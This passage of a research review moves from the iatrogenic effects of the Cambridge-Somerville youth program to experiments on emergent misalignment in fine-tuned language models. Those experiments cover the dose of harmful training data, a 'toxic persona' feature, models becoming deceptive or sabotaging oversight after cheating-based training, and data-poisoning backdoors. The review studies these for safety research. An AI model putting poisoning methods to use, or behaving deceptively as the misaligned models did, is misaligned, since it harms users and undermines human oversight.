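The treated men did worse than the controls on some measures but not on others. Equal numbers of treated and control men had a criminal conviction, but among those with a record, 78% of the treated men had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the controls. About 9.5% of each group had died, though the treated men had died six years younger on average. Similar shares of the two groups had received treatment for alcoholism or stayed in a mental hospital. In the questionnaire, which fewer than half of the men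 in each group returned, the treated men reported more alcoholism and more stress-related illness, and 29% of them had white-collar or professional jobs, compared with 43% of the controls.

McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so some differences may have arisen by chance. The treated men did worse on every outcome that differed significantly, which chance alone would not usually produce. But drinking, crime, illness and poor jobs tend to occur in the same people, so this pattern is weaker evidence against chance than it would be if the outcomes were independent.

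Her first analysis also counted men whose matched partners she could not find, so the two groups were no longer perfectly matched. She corrected this in 1981 by using only the 241 pairs in which she had found both men, and again reported harm.

### Attention, cooperation and a second summer at camp

In 1999, Dishion, McCord and Poulin examined whether the harm depended on how much of the program a boy had received. According to *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* (Weiss, Caron and colleagues, 2005), they found that boys who received the most attention from their counselors were the most likely to show negative effects, and that the harm occurred mainly in families that cooperated with the program.

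The most striking result concerned summer camp. Boys who went once did no worse than their partners. According to Gottfredson, boys who went more than once were about ten times as likely as their partners to have bad outcomes. At face value, this suggests a threshold between the first stay and the second. But the result groups together all boys who went more than once, so it doesn't show whether a third or fourth summer did further damage.

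The ten-to-one ratio may also rest on few people, because a comparison of matched pairs normally counts only pairs in which one man turned out badly and the other did not. If there were eleven such pairs, split ten to one, the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 1.4. With twenty-two pairs, split twenty to two, the lower limit would be 2.4.

The larger problem is that the coin toss decided which boys had a counselor, but not how much counseling they received or whether they went to camp. McCord explained in a 2003 essay, reprinted as *Cures That Harm* (2009), that counselors visited as often as once a week when that seemed necessary, so a boy who was getting into trouble would tend to get more help. The same problem affects therapy studies when patients who improve slowly stay for more sessions. Weiss, Caron and colleagues also apply this argument to cooperation, since parents may cooperate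 more when their son's problems continue. However, a harmful program would also do most of its damage in families that cooperated with it, so the finding about cooperation fits both explanations.

### What the matched partner can rule out

Dishion, McCord and Poulin compared each camper with his own partner instead of with treated boys who stayed at home. This controls for most differences that existed before the program. If a counselor chose a boy for camp because of his troubled home, the partner probably came from a similar home.

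The comparison cannot deal with differences that arose later. If a boy began stealing at twelve and his counselor sent him to camp in response, his partner had not necessarily begun stealing too. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

- Camp is harmless, and 30% of boys in both groups get into trouble during the program, independently of their partners.
- Of the boys who get into trouble, 60% turn out badly as adults, compared with 20% of the rest. The overall rate is therefore 32%.
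- Counselors send exactly the troubled boys to camp.

Then 60% of the campers turn out badly, compared with 32% of their partners. Only the camper turns out badly in 0.60 × 0.68 = 41% of pairs, and only the partner in 0.40 × 0.32 = 13%. A harmless camp would therefore appear harmful, by a ratio of about three to one.

To reach ten to one in the same way, about 82% of the repeat campers would have to turn out badly. Selection would need to be very strong to explain the whole result, but it could easily explain part of it. Boys who went once did no worse than their partners, but this does not rule out selection, because counselors may have sent only the most worrying boys a second time.

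There is little direct evidence on how counselors chose which boys to send to camp. Before the program, the staff had predicted delinquency for 41% of the boys who later went to camp and 33% of those who never went, a difference that could be due to chance. Gottfredson points out that the relevant figure is for boys who went at least twice, which Dishion, McCord and Poulin did not report. In 2005, McCord and other colleagues acknowledged that the camp group might be biased toward deviance in an unknown way.

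The matched partners make this better evidence than a comparison of treated boys who received different amounts of help. It is still much weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigns boys to either one or two summers at camp.

### Deaths over seventy-two years

Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, checked whether the treated men were still dying earlier. By the end of 2017, 446 of the 506 men had died and 42 were alive, aged about 84 to 92. The researchers could not trace the other 18 and dropped their pairs, leaving 235 pairs.

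| Outcome | Pairs with only the treated man affected | Pairs with only the control affected | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead by the end of 2017 | 23 | 13 | 1.05 (0.99–1.11) |
| Dead before age 40 | 15 | 13 | 1.15 (0.55–2.43) |
| Death from unnatural causes | 16 | 13 | 1.19 (0.65–2.18) |

The last row covers only the 186 pairs in which both men had died and the cause of death was known. None of the differences is significant, nor is the difference in how soon the men died (hazard ratio 1.18, interval 0.98 to 1.41).

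These results weaken the claim that the program shortened lives, especially since McCord's original finding rested on only about 24 deaths in each group. They do not rule out harm, because all four estimates are worse for the treated men and the last interval includes a death rate 41% higher than the controls'. Comparing all treated men with all controls also cannot show whether repeat campers died earlier, because the majority who never went to camp twice would dilute any effect on the repeat campers.

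The mortality study did not examine crime in old age, so its null result does not overturn McCord's findings on repeated offending or drinking. It is still a reason to be less confident in them. Welsh and colleagues report that Farrington and Hawkins think the harm seen in middle age may have been rather weak.

### How friends reward rule-breaking

McCord at first considered several explanations that had nothing to do with camp. For example, the boys might have come to depend on help, or expected more from life than they later got. She found some support only for disappointed expectations, because treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. Disappointed expectations could also explain a dose effect if longer help raised a boy's hopes further.

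She, Dishion and Poulin later favored "deviancy training" as the explanation. A boy boasts about stealing something, and his friends laugh or look impressed. Their approval encourages him to tell more such stories, and the others learn that these stories earn attention. Over time the boys come to see rule-breaking as normal and do more of it. Summer camp gave the program's boys many hours together with little supervision. According to Weiss, Caron and colleagues, the process should be strongest in early adolescence, in loosely organized groups and among boys who already misbehave.

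The Cambridge-Somerville evidence only partly fits this account. The program was mostly individual help, and nobody recorded what the boys talked about at camp. Dishion, McCord and Poulin wrote that high-risk boys did not dominate the camps, although their explanation applies best when such boys are grouped together. The bad outcomes they counted also included schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which a friend's approval is unlikely to cause.

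Gottfredson found more direct evidence in a study where observers watched children in after-school programs. The children rewarded one another for talking about rule-breaking, mostly during less structured activities, when violent behavior was also more common. More adult supervision did not eliminate the effect. The study shows that this process occurs in programs meant to prevent delinquency, but not that it affects participants thirty years later.

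Weiss, Caron and colleagues object that group treatment adds little to what adolescents already hear from friends. Adolescents spend about a third of their waking hours with peers, or roughly 37 hours a week if they sleep eight hours a night. A 90-minute weekly session would add about 4% to that, even if the group boasted the whole time. The objection applies less to camp, where boys spend whole days together. A two-week stay would include 224 waking hours, about as many as adolescents ordinarily spend with peers in six weeks.

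### Harm and exposure in other programs

The best-known later case is the Adolescent Transitions Program, which offered group sessions to parents, to adolescents or to both. A year later, teachers reported more problem behavior among adolescents who had attended group sessions without their parents than among controls. Self-reported smoking also rose in the conditions with adolescent groups. *Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* reports that deviancy training, in which peers approve of deviant behavior, predicted later growth in smoking and delinquency when it occurred during unstructured moments in those groups. This is a kind of dose effect, with peer approval as the dose, but the adolescents themselves determined how much they received.

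Weiss, Caron and colleagues consider even the basic finding of harm weak. Several of the effects were only marginally significant, breath tests did not confirm the rise in smoking, and the researchers had not randomly assigned one of the two control groups. Weiss and colleagues also ran 18 new meta-analytic tests across studies, and 17 did not support the idea that group treatment harms antisocial adolescents. But Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still says the Cambridge-Somerville data support peer deviancy as a cause of harm.

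Data on exposure from two programs do not show harm rising steadily with dose. In PATHE, a project in South Carolina, researchers randomly assigned 1,161 pupils at risk of academic or behavioral problems to extra counseling and tutoring or to a control group. Treated pupils reported more drug use than controls in six of seven schools, but the difference was large in only one (d = 0.52). Pupils in that school averaged 8 contacts with a specialist, compared with averages of 11 to 32 in the other schools. Gottfredson noticed that the specialists there could not recite the program's principles, so the quality of the help may have mattered more than the quantity.

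A London trial randomly assigned schools to a program meant to prevent pupils from being excluded. *London Education and Inclusion Project (LEIP)* reports that pupils who attended up to 75% of the sessions were more likely than controls to report an exclusion. Pupils who attended more sessions, or none, did no worse than controls. Exclusion may have kept some pupils from attending, and pupils already in conflict with their school may have been the most likely to drop out. A partial dose could also cause harm by bringing troubled pupils together but ending before they learn anything useful. Only random assignment to shorter and longer versions of the program could separate these explanations.

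## Number and share of harmful fine-tuning examples

Researchers set the dose themselves in fine-tuning experiments, which avoids the main weakness of the Cambridge-Somerville study. But the dose of harmful examples can mean their number, their share of the dataset, or the number of topics they cover.

The effects of the number and share of harmful examples are hard to separate because most experiments change both at once. In a dataset of 6,000 examples, going from 25% to 50% harmful adds 1,500 harmful examples and removes 1,500 good ones, and either change could make the model worse. To separate the effects, a researcher can keep the number of harmful examples constant and add good ones, or train only on harmful examples and vary how many there are.

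### OpenAI's mixtures of good and bad data

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed either secure and insecure code or correct and subtly incorrect health advice. They then asked each model 44 questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

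Models fine-tuned on health advice became misaligned when 25% of the examples (1,500) were bad. Models fine-tuned on code became misaligned only at 75% (4,500 examples), and only mildly. Wang and colleagues warn that 25% is not a lower limit, because other researchers have changed models' behavior with much smaller shares of bad data.

Ten of the 44 test questions were about health, such as how to treat a hangover, so the test was much closer to the health data than to the code. For those ten questions, a harmful answer from the health model is arguably what it was trained to give, not spillover from that training. The gap between 25% and 75% therefore does not show that models are less affected by bad code than by bad health advice.

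Insecure code also produced less misalignment than bad advice when all of the data was bad. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because models trained on insecure code often answer with code, which their grader does not count as misaligned. A weaker effect requires a larger share of bad data before a test can detect it. Suppose misalignment rises linearly to 60% with purely bad health advice and to 10% with purely bad code, and a test can detect only rates above 5%. The test would detect the effect of health advice at a share of about 8% and the effect of code at 50%, although neither line has a threshold.

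### A feature that rises at 5%

Wang and colleagues also studied the models' internal activations. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations in GPT-4o's middle layer as a sum of a few patterns from a catalogue of 2.1 million. Each pattern, or feature, tends to be active in texts that have something in common.

The researchers picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after training on bad data and tested each one by adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o. The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

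GPT-4o's original training text contains many kinds of characters, and the model can write in the style of each. Fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject strengthens whatever makes that advice more probable, including the patterns for characters who would give it. Those patterns also affect the model's answers on other subjects, so the effect could spread to them.

When 5% of the examples were bad (300 of 6,000), training on either code or health advice already made the toxic persona feature substantially more active, but the misalignment rate on the 44 test questions was still 0%. The feature also became more active in a model that the researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the 44 questions too, but other tests found more deception and more sabotage of human oversight.

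However, how much a feature rises during fine-tuning is a poor guide to how close a model is to misbehaving. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Adding some of these features artificially caused misalignment, but the size of a feature's rise during fine-tuning did not predict the strength of its effect.

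A similar gap appeared in the small, unreviewed forum experiment where 5% bad medical advice produced 28% of the full shift in activations. The experiment used two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. With the original questions, a judge flagged a meaningful share of answers only when all of the advice was bad. The researcher then used an AI agent to search for more sensitive questions, which lowered the detection threshold to 50% bad advice. Some of the better questions offered fixed options or raised the stakes.

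Both tests used the same models, so the change in questions alone moved the threshold from 100% to 50%. The 28% figure is less certain because two models trained on different samples of good advice would also end up with slightly different activations, so bad advice may not have caused all of the shift.

### Four domains from 10% to 90% correct

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples. Each set covered code, finance, health or law, and 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of its examples were correct. For finance, health and law, they tested obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers separately. This gave 35 mixtures, and they trained on each three times.

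The paper contradicts itself about low doses. Its results section reports that 10 to 25% incorrect data had insignificant effects on both performance and moral alignment. Its discussion reports that misaligned and dangerous outputs rose tenfold at the same doses. Its abstract reports that performance fell dramatically but alignment did not.

According to the paper's description of its curves, misalignment in finance, health and law became noticeable only when more than 75% of the data was incorrect. Mixing correct and incorrect code had no effect on moral alignment. Performance in the three advice domains rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct data and then levelled off. These results do not clearly support the paper's main conclusion that models need at least 50% correct data to recover.

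The right-hand end of the curves is also misleading because the point for 100% correct data is the original GPT-4o without fine-tuning, not a model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct examples. The difference between 90% and 100% therefore combines the effect of 10% incorrect data with the effect of fine-tuning itself.

For health advice, Ouyang and colleagues found a threshold of more than 75% bad data, while Wang and colleagues found one of 25% with the same model and number of examples. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word. A model that has a one-in-five chance of giving a harmful answer under random sampling will usually give only harmless answers at temperature 0. The test would then not detect misalignment until harmful answers became more probable than harmless ones.

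### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations, varying the share of code from 0 to 100%. They asked the eight standard questions both without special instructions and with an instruction to put the answer into a template as a Python string (text inside a program). The template made the prompt look more like the insecure-code data.

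| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With plain questions, GPT-4o seems to tolerate fine-tuning data that is more than 90% bad. With the template, misalignment is already close to its plateau at 20% bad data, and Dubiński and colleagues still found it at 5%. Any threshold measured in these models would therefore depend heavily on the format of the prompt.

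The kind of good data in the mixture probably matters too. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so the type of request didn't indicate whether the answer should be secure. In the mixtures of code and chat, a model can fit all the data by behaving badly on coding requests and well in conversation. The plain questions resemble conversation, so they bring out the good behavior. This would explain why Wang and colleagues saw some misalignment at 75% insecure code while GPT-4o showed almost none at 90% in the newer experiment, though the two groups also used different questions and graders.

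Dubiński and colleagues found a similar split when good and bad examples differed only in subject. They trained the models on 6,000 recipes, in which the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients and the others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they changed "How do I make a quick buck?" to ask about the maritime industry, 4.3% of answers were misaligned. The rate was 8.7% for a question about being bored on a fishing trip and 1.4% for one about a seafood dinner party. Misaligned answers about the dinner party may partly reflect the recipes, because the topics are close, but that is less likely for the question about money.

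Results also varied between questions in ways the averages don't show. On some questions, misalignment measured with the code template peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, while on others it appeared abruptly above a certain share. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code, and the gap between peak and trough was larger than chance would explain. They do not know why misalignment sometimes falls as the share of insecure code rises.

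### Is 1% enough?

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that mixing 1% bad medical advice into ordinary instruction-following data reduced honesty by more than 20%. With about 10,000 ordinary examples, 1% is only about 100 bad ones.

The result holds for one model on one measure. That measure is whether a model, under pressure, contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% compared with the original model, and by more than 30% compared with a model fine-tuned only on the ordinary data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same share of bad advice lowered honesty by 8%. These are relative changes, so a 25% fall takes a score of 60 to 45.

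On a separate test of deception, Hu and colleagues report that Qwen became more deceptive with 2% bad advice and that Llama needed about 30%:

| Share of bad advice | Qwen2.5-7B, deceptive answers | Llama-3.1-8B, deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.7% | 26.9% |
| Ordinary data only | 18.9% | 25.7% |
| 2% | 22.8% | not reported |
| 5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 23.5% |
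| 30% | not reported | 30.6% |
| 50% | not reported | 26.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, in which case Qwen's rise from 18.9% to 22.8% would be seven more deceptive answers and Llama's rise from 25.7% to 30.6% would be nine. Differences this small can easily occur by chance. Llama's supposed threshold at 30% is especially doubtful because the model trained on 50% bad advice was slightly less deceptive than the original model. Qwen's figures rise at every step and seem to level off after 10%, which looks more like diminishing returns than a threshold.

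In another experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the share of simulated users with biased views instead of the share of bad examples. They trained Llama on the conversations the users rated highest. Its deception rate was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when a tenth were, 28.8% when a fifth were, 33.5% when half were and 36.5% when all were. The overall rise is clearer than the effect of the first tenth of biased users.

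### Changing the number while the share stays at 100%

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad advice alone and varied the number of examples. Their main model was OLMo 3 7B, an open model. After training on all 5,900 examples of bad career advice, it gave misaligned answers to the 44 test questions about 45% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the examples (295) produced slightly more misalignment than the full set, and training on 1% (59) produced little.

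This looks like a threshold between 59 and 295 examples followed by a plateau, but the runs with fewer examples also had fewer training steps. With a batch size of 16 and one pass over the data, training takes 369 steps on the full set, 19 on 295 examples, and 4 on 59. Paulo and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. If they used the same schedule for the smallest set, training ended before the learning rate reached its full value.

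They checked this by repeating examples until every model had received about the same number of updates. The 1% of examples with the most influence on misalignment produced most of the effect of the full set, while the 1% with the least influence had almost no effect. So 59 examples can produce most of the effect if they are the most influential ones and the model trains on them repeatedly.

The experiment also shows that the effective dose varies from one example to another. Paulo and colleagues estimated how strongly training on each example pushes the model toward misaligned answers, then tested these estimates by retraining the model on selected examples. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% of the data they used. The most influential examples tend to be flatly and confidently wrong, such as advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked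 undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to an experienced engineer.

Part of the difference comes from how well the model learned the narrow task of giving bad career advice. It did so slightly less than 80% of the time after training on the least influential fifth of the examples, compared with about 95% after training on the full set. The ranking of examples by influence also differs between models, so the same number of bad examples may be a larger dose for one model than for another.

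The form of the text also matters. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same content clearly changed behavior after a language model had turned it into questions and answers.

### How much good data protects a model

Fine-tuning on 295 bad examples misaligned OLMo, while 300 left GPT-4o at 0% in Wang and colleagues' mixtures. The datasets and test questions come from the same OpenAI project, but OLMo's fine-tuning data contained no good examples, while GPT-4o's contained 5,700. This suggests that good examples counteract bad ones and that the share of bad examples matters as well as the number. The evidence is limited, though, because the comparison is between studies with different models, graders and subjects of advice.

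By contrast, research on data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately plants harmful examples, suggests that the number of harmful examples matters far more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of very different sizes and gave the largest over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Roughly the same number of planted documents was enough to poison every model. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models.

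These poisoning attacks teach a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Clean examples lack the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken that association. Emergent misalignment on ordinary questions has no such trigger, and good examples teach the opposite behavior. If this explanation is right, the share of bad examples should matter most when good and bad examples look alike, and their number should matter most when the model can distinguish them. The misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found with the code template would then be closer to the poisoning case, which fits how little it changed between 20% and 90% insecure code. Nobody has yet tested this directly by adding increasing numbers of good examples to an emergent-misalignment dataset while holding the number of bad ones constant.

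### The same amount of bad data in four domains

Nadaf instead varied the number of domains the bad data covered, from one to four, while keeping the total at 230,447 tokens (words or pieces of words). This time his main measure was only the gain in log probability of the ready-made misaligned answers, measured in nats.

A model trained on four domains may change more simply because it learns something separate from each. To control for this, Nadaf trained one add-on to the model for each domain, using as much bad data as that domain had in the mixture, and added the four together without further training. Varied data might also make any kind of answer more probable, so he trained another model on harmless data from four domains.

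| Training | Gain in log probability of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad data from four domains together | 128.2 |
| Four separately trained add-ons, combined | 115.6 |
| Harmless data from four domains | 115.2 |

Training on the four kinds of bad data together therefore added about 13 nats beyond either control, or about a tenth of the total gain. This is well below the 44 nats that Nadaf had set in advance as a meaningful effect. Harmless data also produced most of the total gain, so the raw gain is a poor measure of misalignment.

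The combined add-ons are also a weak control, because combining them destroyed much of what each had learned. The result scored lower than three of the four add-ons did alone. When Nadaf instead measured the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, the mixture did 9 nats worse than the combined add-ons but 6 nats better than the harmless mixture.

Judging the models' answers did not confirm that spreading the data across domains has an effect. The model trained on four domains gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one domain, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). A model trained on code and financial advice gave misaligned answers 41.0% of the time. The rate was 1.0% for the model trained on the harmless mixture, so variety alone does not cause misalignment. It remains uncertain whether variety makes bad data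 worse, because the evidence comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model and the result depends on the measure used.

### Is the threshold in the model or in the test?

Much of the apparent threshold comes from how the models are tested. The same fine-tuned models looked safe when asked plain questions but misaligned when prompted with a code template, and the forum experiment detected a problem at half the dose when it used better questions. A test with few answers can also miss a low rate of misalignment. If 1% of a model's answers are misaligned, a sample of 44 independent answers has a 64% chance of including no misaligned answers.

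Nadaf's experiment with the persona direction shows how a gradual internal change can produce what looks like a threshold. As he added more of the direction, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6% and 19.8%, then peaked at 45.4%. The weakest additions changed the model's activations but almost none of its judged answers. Fine-tuning on 5% bad data could similarly make the toxic persona feature more active, but not enough to change the answers.

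Behavior could still have a real threshold. A harmful answer can stay extremely improbable while the activations shift, then become common over a narrow range of doses. Someone asking the model ordinary questions would see a threshold regardless of how the activations change. Dubiński and colleagues saw abrupt rises on some questions, which is consistent with this.

None of these experiments shows a dose of bad data below which a model stays unchanged. The toxic persona feature's activation had already risen at 5%, the lowest dose for which Wang and colleagues report it. To find out whether misbehavior itself has a threshold, researchers would need to train models at many closely spaced doses below 5%, with the same number of training steps at each, and directly measure the probability of harmful answers to questions both close to the training data and far from it.

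## Training steps and the moment broad misalignment appears

In the mixture experiments, researchers varied the data and tested each model at the end of training. They can also keep the data fixed and save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, after any step of a single run. Each checkpoint is the same model at a different dose, so testing the checkpoints shows whether spillover grows together with the target effect or only after it.

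### Insecure code in thirteen models

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and on secure code as a control. The open models had between 4 and 671 billion weights. They trained each open model twice with different random seeds, which fix chance choices such as the order of the examples. Alignment results are missing for one of these 24 runs.

The main test consists of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and a judge scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run as misaligned if the average score was significantly lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. This comparison controls for any harm from fine-tuning on code in general.

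GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both runs. Three others did so in one of two runs. With 23 comparisons, about one should come out significant by chance, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored significantly better after training on insecure code in its second run. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, six of the seven misaligned runs remained significant, including both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B.

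Those two models each have more than 200 billion weights. Across all 13 models, larger models tended to show larger effects (r = 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein read this as a sign of a size threshold, but they acknowledge that a few very large models could produce the whole correlation. The effect is rare only when models are trained on insecure code. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 open models scored as misaligned.

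For each of the seven misaligned runs, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the secure-code version. They also measured how much of the task the model had learned by then, as the rise in insecure coding so far divided by the rise over the whole run of about 40 steps. At 100%, the model's code was as insecure as it would be at the end. The last column of the table gives the same kind of checkpoint for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs.

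| Run | Last step without detected misalignment | Task learned by then | Last step without detected loss of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 99% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 97% | no loss detected |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100% | no loss detected |
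| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87% | 32 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before the test detected misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining and can be avoided. Stopping training at the right checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the task learning in five of the seven runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

This method requires access to checkpoints, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to work around this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on one portion of the data at a time. Small portions produced no measurable change and large ones skipped past the transition, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate instead.

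### What a clean checkpoint can miss

The last clean step is the last one at which a particular test found nothing, so it depends on the size of the test. Suppose the gap between the insecure and secure versions of a model grows by 0.03 points at every step, with no threshold, and reaches 1.2 points at step 40, about where Qwen3-235B ended. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 3, a test with 720 completions per version has an 80% chance of detecting the gap from about step 15. A test with 7,200 completions would reach that chance at about step 5, and one with 72 would not reach it before the run ended.

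Qwen3-235B's second run, whose last clean step was 12, is compatible with a steady rise of this kind. Its first run ended with a gap of about 1 point, so a steady rise would have reached about 0.6 points by step 24, the last clean step. A test with all 720 completions should nearly always detect a gap of that size, so this run suggests a real delay. Both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 also suggest a real delay. Their final gaps were 3.1 and 4.4 points, so a steady rise would have reached 0.6 to 0.9 points by step 8. In the run that Schreiber and Goldstein plot, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply.

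Some tests probably used far fewer than 720 completions. In its first run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended with a gap of 1.34 points that was not significant, although Qwen3-235B's smaller gap of 1.02 points was significant. With 720 usable completions per version, a gap of 1.34 on a ten-point scale would be significant however much the scores varied. Many completions must therefore have been left out, probably because the researchers excluded answers that the judge marked as code. The smaller samples may have made the count of misaligned runs too low.

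The search rule also tends to place the start of misalignment too late. It starts at the end of the run and moves backward until it finds a checkpoint without a significant difference. If a model is misaligned at three successive checkpoints before the last one, a test that detects this 80% of the time at each checkpoint will miss at least one about half the time. The search would then stop at a missed checkpoint and label it safe.

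Schreiber and Goldstein checked whether early-stopped models were as safe as they looked by giving them hostile system prompts, such as one telling them to be evil. With that prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the version trained on secure code (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). With hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B was instead closer to its fully trained version, giving misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained version and 21 to 27% for the secure-code version. Most of the change in Qwen3-235B had therefore happened by the time the researchers stopped training, although the ordinary test had not detected it. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar gap in their mixtures between plain questions and the code template.

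A stricter definition would put the onset of misalignment later. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) counts misalignment as having emerged only if the shift is statistically significant and also larger than the shifts that harmless fine-tuning produces in the same model. Its test has 200 multiple-choice questions with 20 samples each. The second condition excludes trivial changes, which a large enough test could show to be statistically significant at almost any step.

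### Medical advice and the 39% figure

Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice and report that misalignment emerged, on average, at 38.6% progress, measured by training loss. The figure for code was 93%, measured by progress on the task. Training loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the training answers. It usually falls fastest at the start, but it has no fixed relation to a task score, so the gap between the two figures has no clear meaning.

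The step numbers are easier to compare. With medical advice, the last clean checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4 in 11 models, and the twelfth, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, had none. That checkpoint came at about step 3 on average, compared with step 21 for the seven misaligned runs on code. Medical advice therefore brought misalignment sooner, and no model could have completed 90% of its training progress without becoming misaligned.

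Part of the difference comes from the test, because some of the 240 sentences concern harm and human safety. Some of this early misalignment is therefore arguably the target effect, as with the health questions in OpenAI's test.

TruthfulQA is further from the medical data. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful after the medical training, and in six of them the last clean checkpoint came at 88% of loss progress on average. Schreiber and Goldstein report that early stopping would have worked in four of these six (67%). The seventh model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, had no clean checkpoint for truthfulness either, and including it lowers the share to 57%.

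### Task first, or both together

Schreiber and Goldstein distinguish two patterns in the code runs. In the first, Solve-Then-Generalize, the model learns the narrow task first, and its other behavior changes only if training continues. They suggest that later updates spill over into related subjects. In the second, Generalize-First, the model's other behavior changes from the beginning, as it learns the task. It is as if the model had learned something general, such as being deceptive, and insecure code were one instance of it.

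The distinction is based on truthfulness, which fell significantly in 13 runs. In 11 of these, the model had learned at least 93% of the task by the last clean checkpoint. In the other two, truthfulness began to fall before the model had learned much of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned only 6% by its last clean checkpoint, at step 3, and its code security and truthfulness then fell together (r = 0.89). Llama-3.1-70B had learned none by its last clean checkpoint, at step 12.

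Early stopping works for the first pattern but not for the second, so a developer would want to know which to expect. Knowing the model isn't enough to predict this, because DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Llama-3.1-70B each followed the task-first pattern in their other run, which used the same data and a different seed. Schreiber and Goldstein treat the two patterns as ends of a spectrum and leave open what determines where a run falls.

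They also propose that behavior closely related to the training task changes earlier than more distant behavior, and that truthfulness is closer to insecure code than general alignment is. Truthfulness did fall in more runs (13) than misalignment appeared in (7), but the timing in the table gives the idea little support. Five runs showed both changes. The test detected misalignment first in three of them, the loss of truthfulness first in one, and both at the same checkpoint in one.

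Different measures may thus begin to worsen at different steps of the same run. In the second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, truthfulness began to fall after step 3 and alignment after step 36. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight open models and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ greatly in which kinds had changed. A single misalignment rate can't show when each kind appeared.

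### A sudden turn during training

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the onset inside the model. They fine-tuned a model with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which consists of two lists of numbers. One list picks out a single pattern in the activations, and the other sets what to add when that pattern is present. The researchers reported that the adapter's direction turned suddenly during training and that the model's behavior changed sharply from aligned to misaligned.

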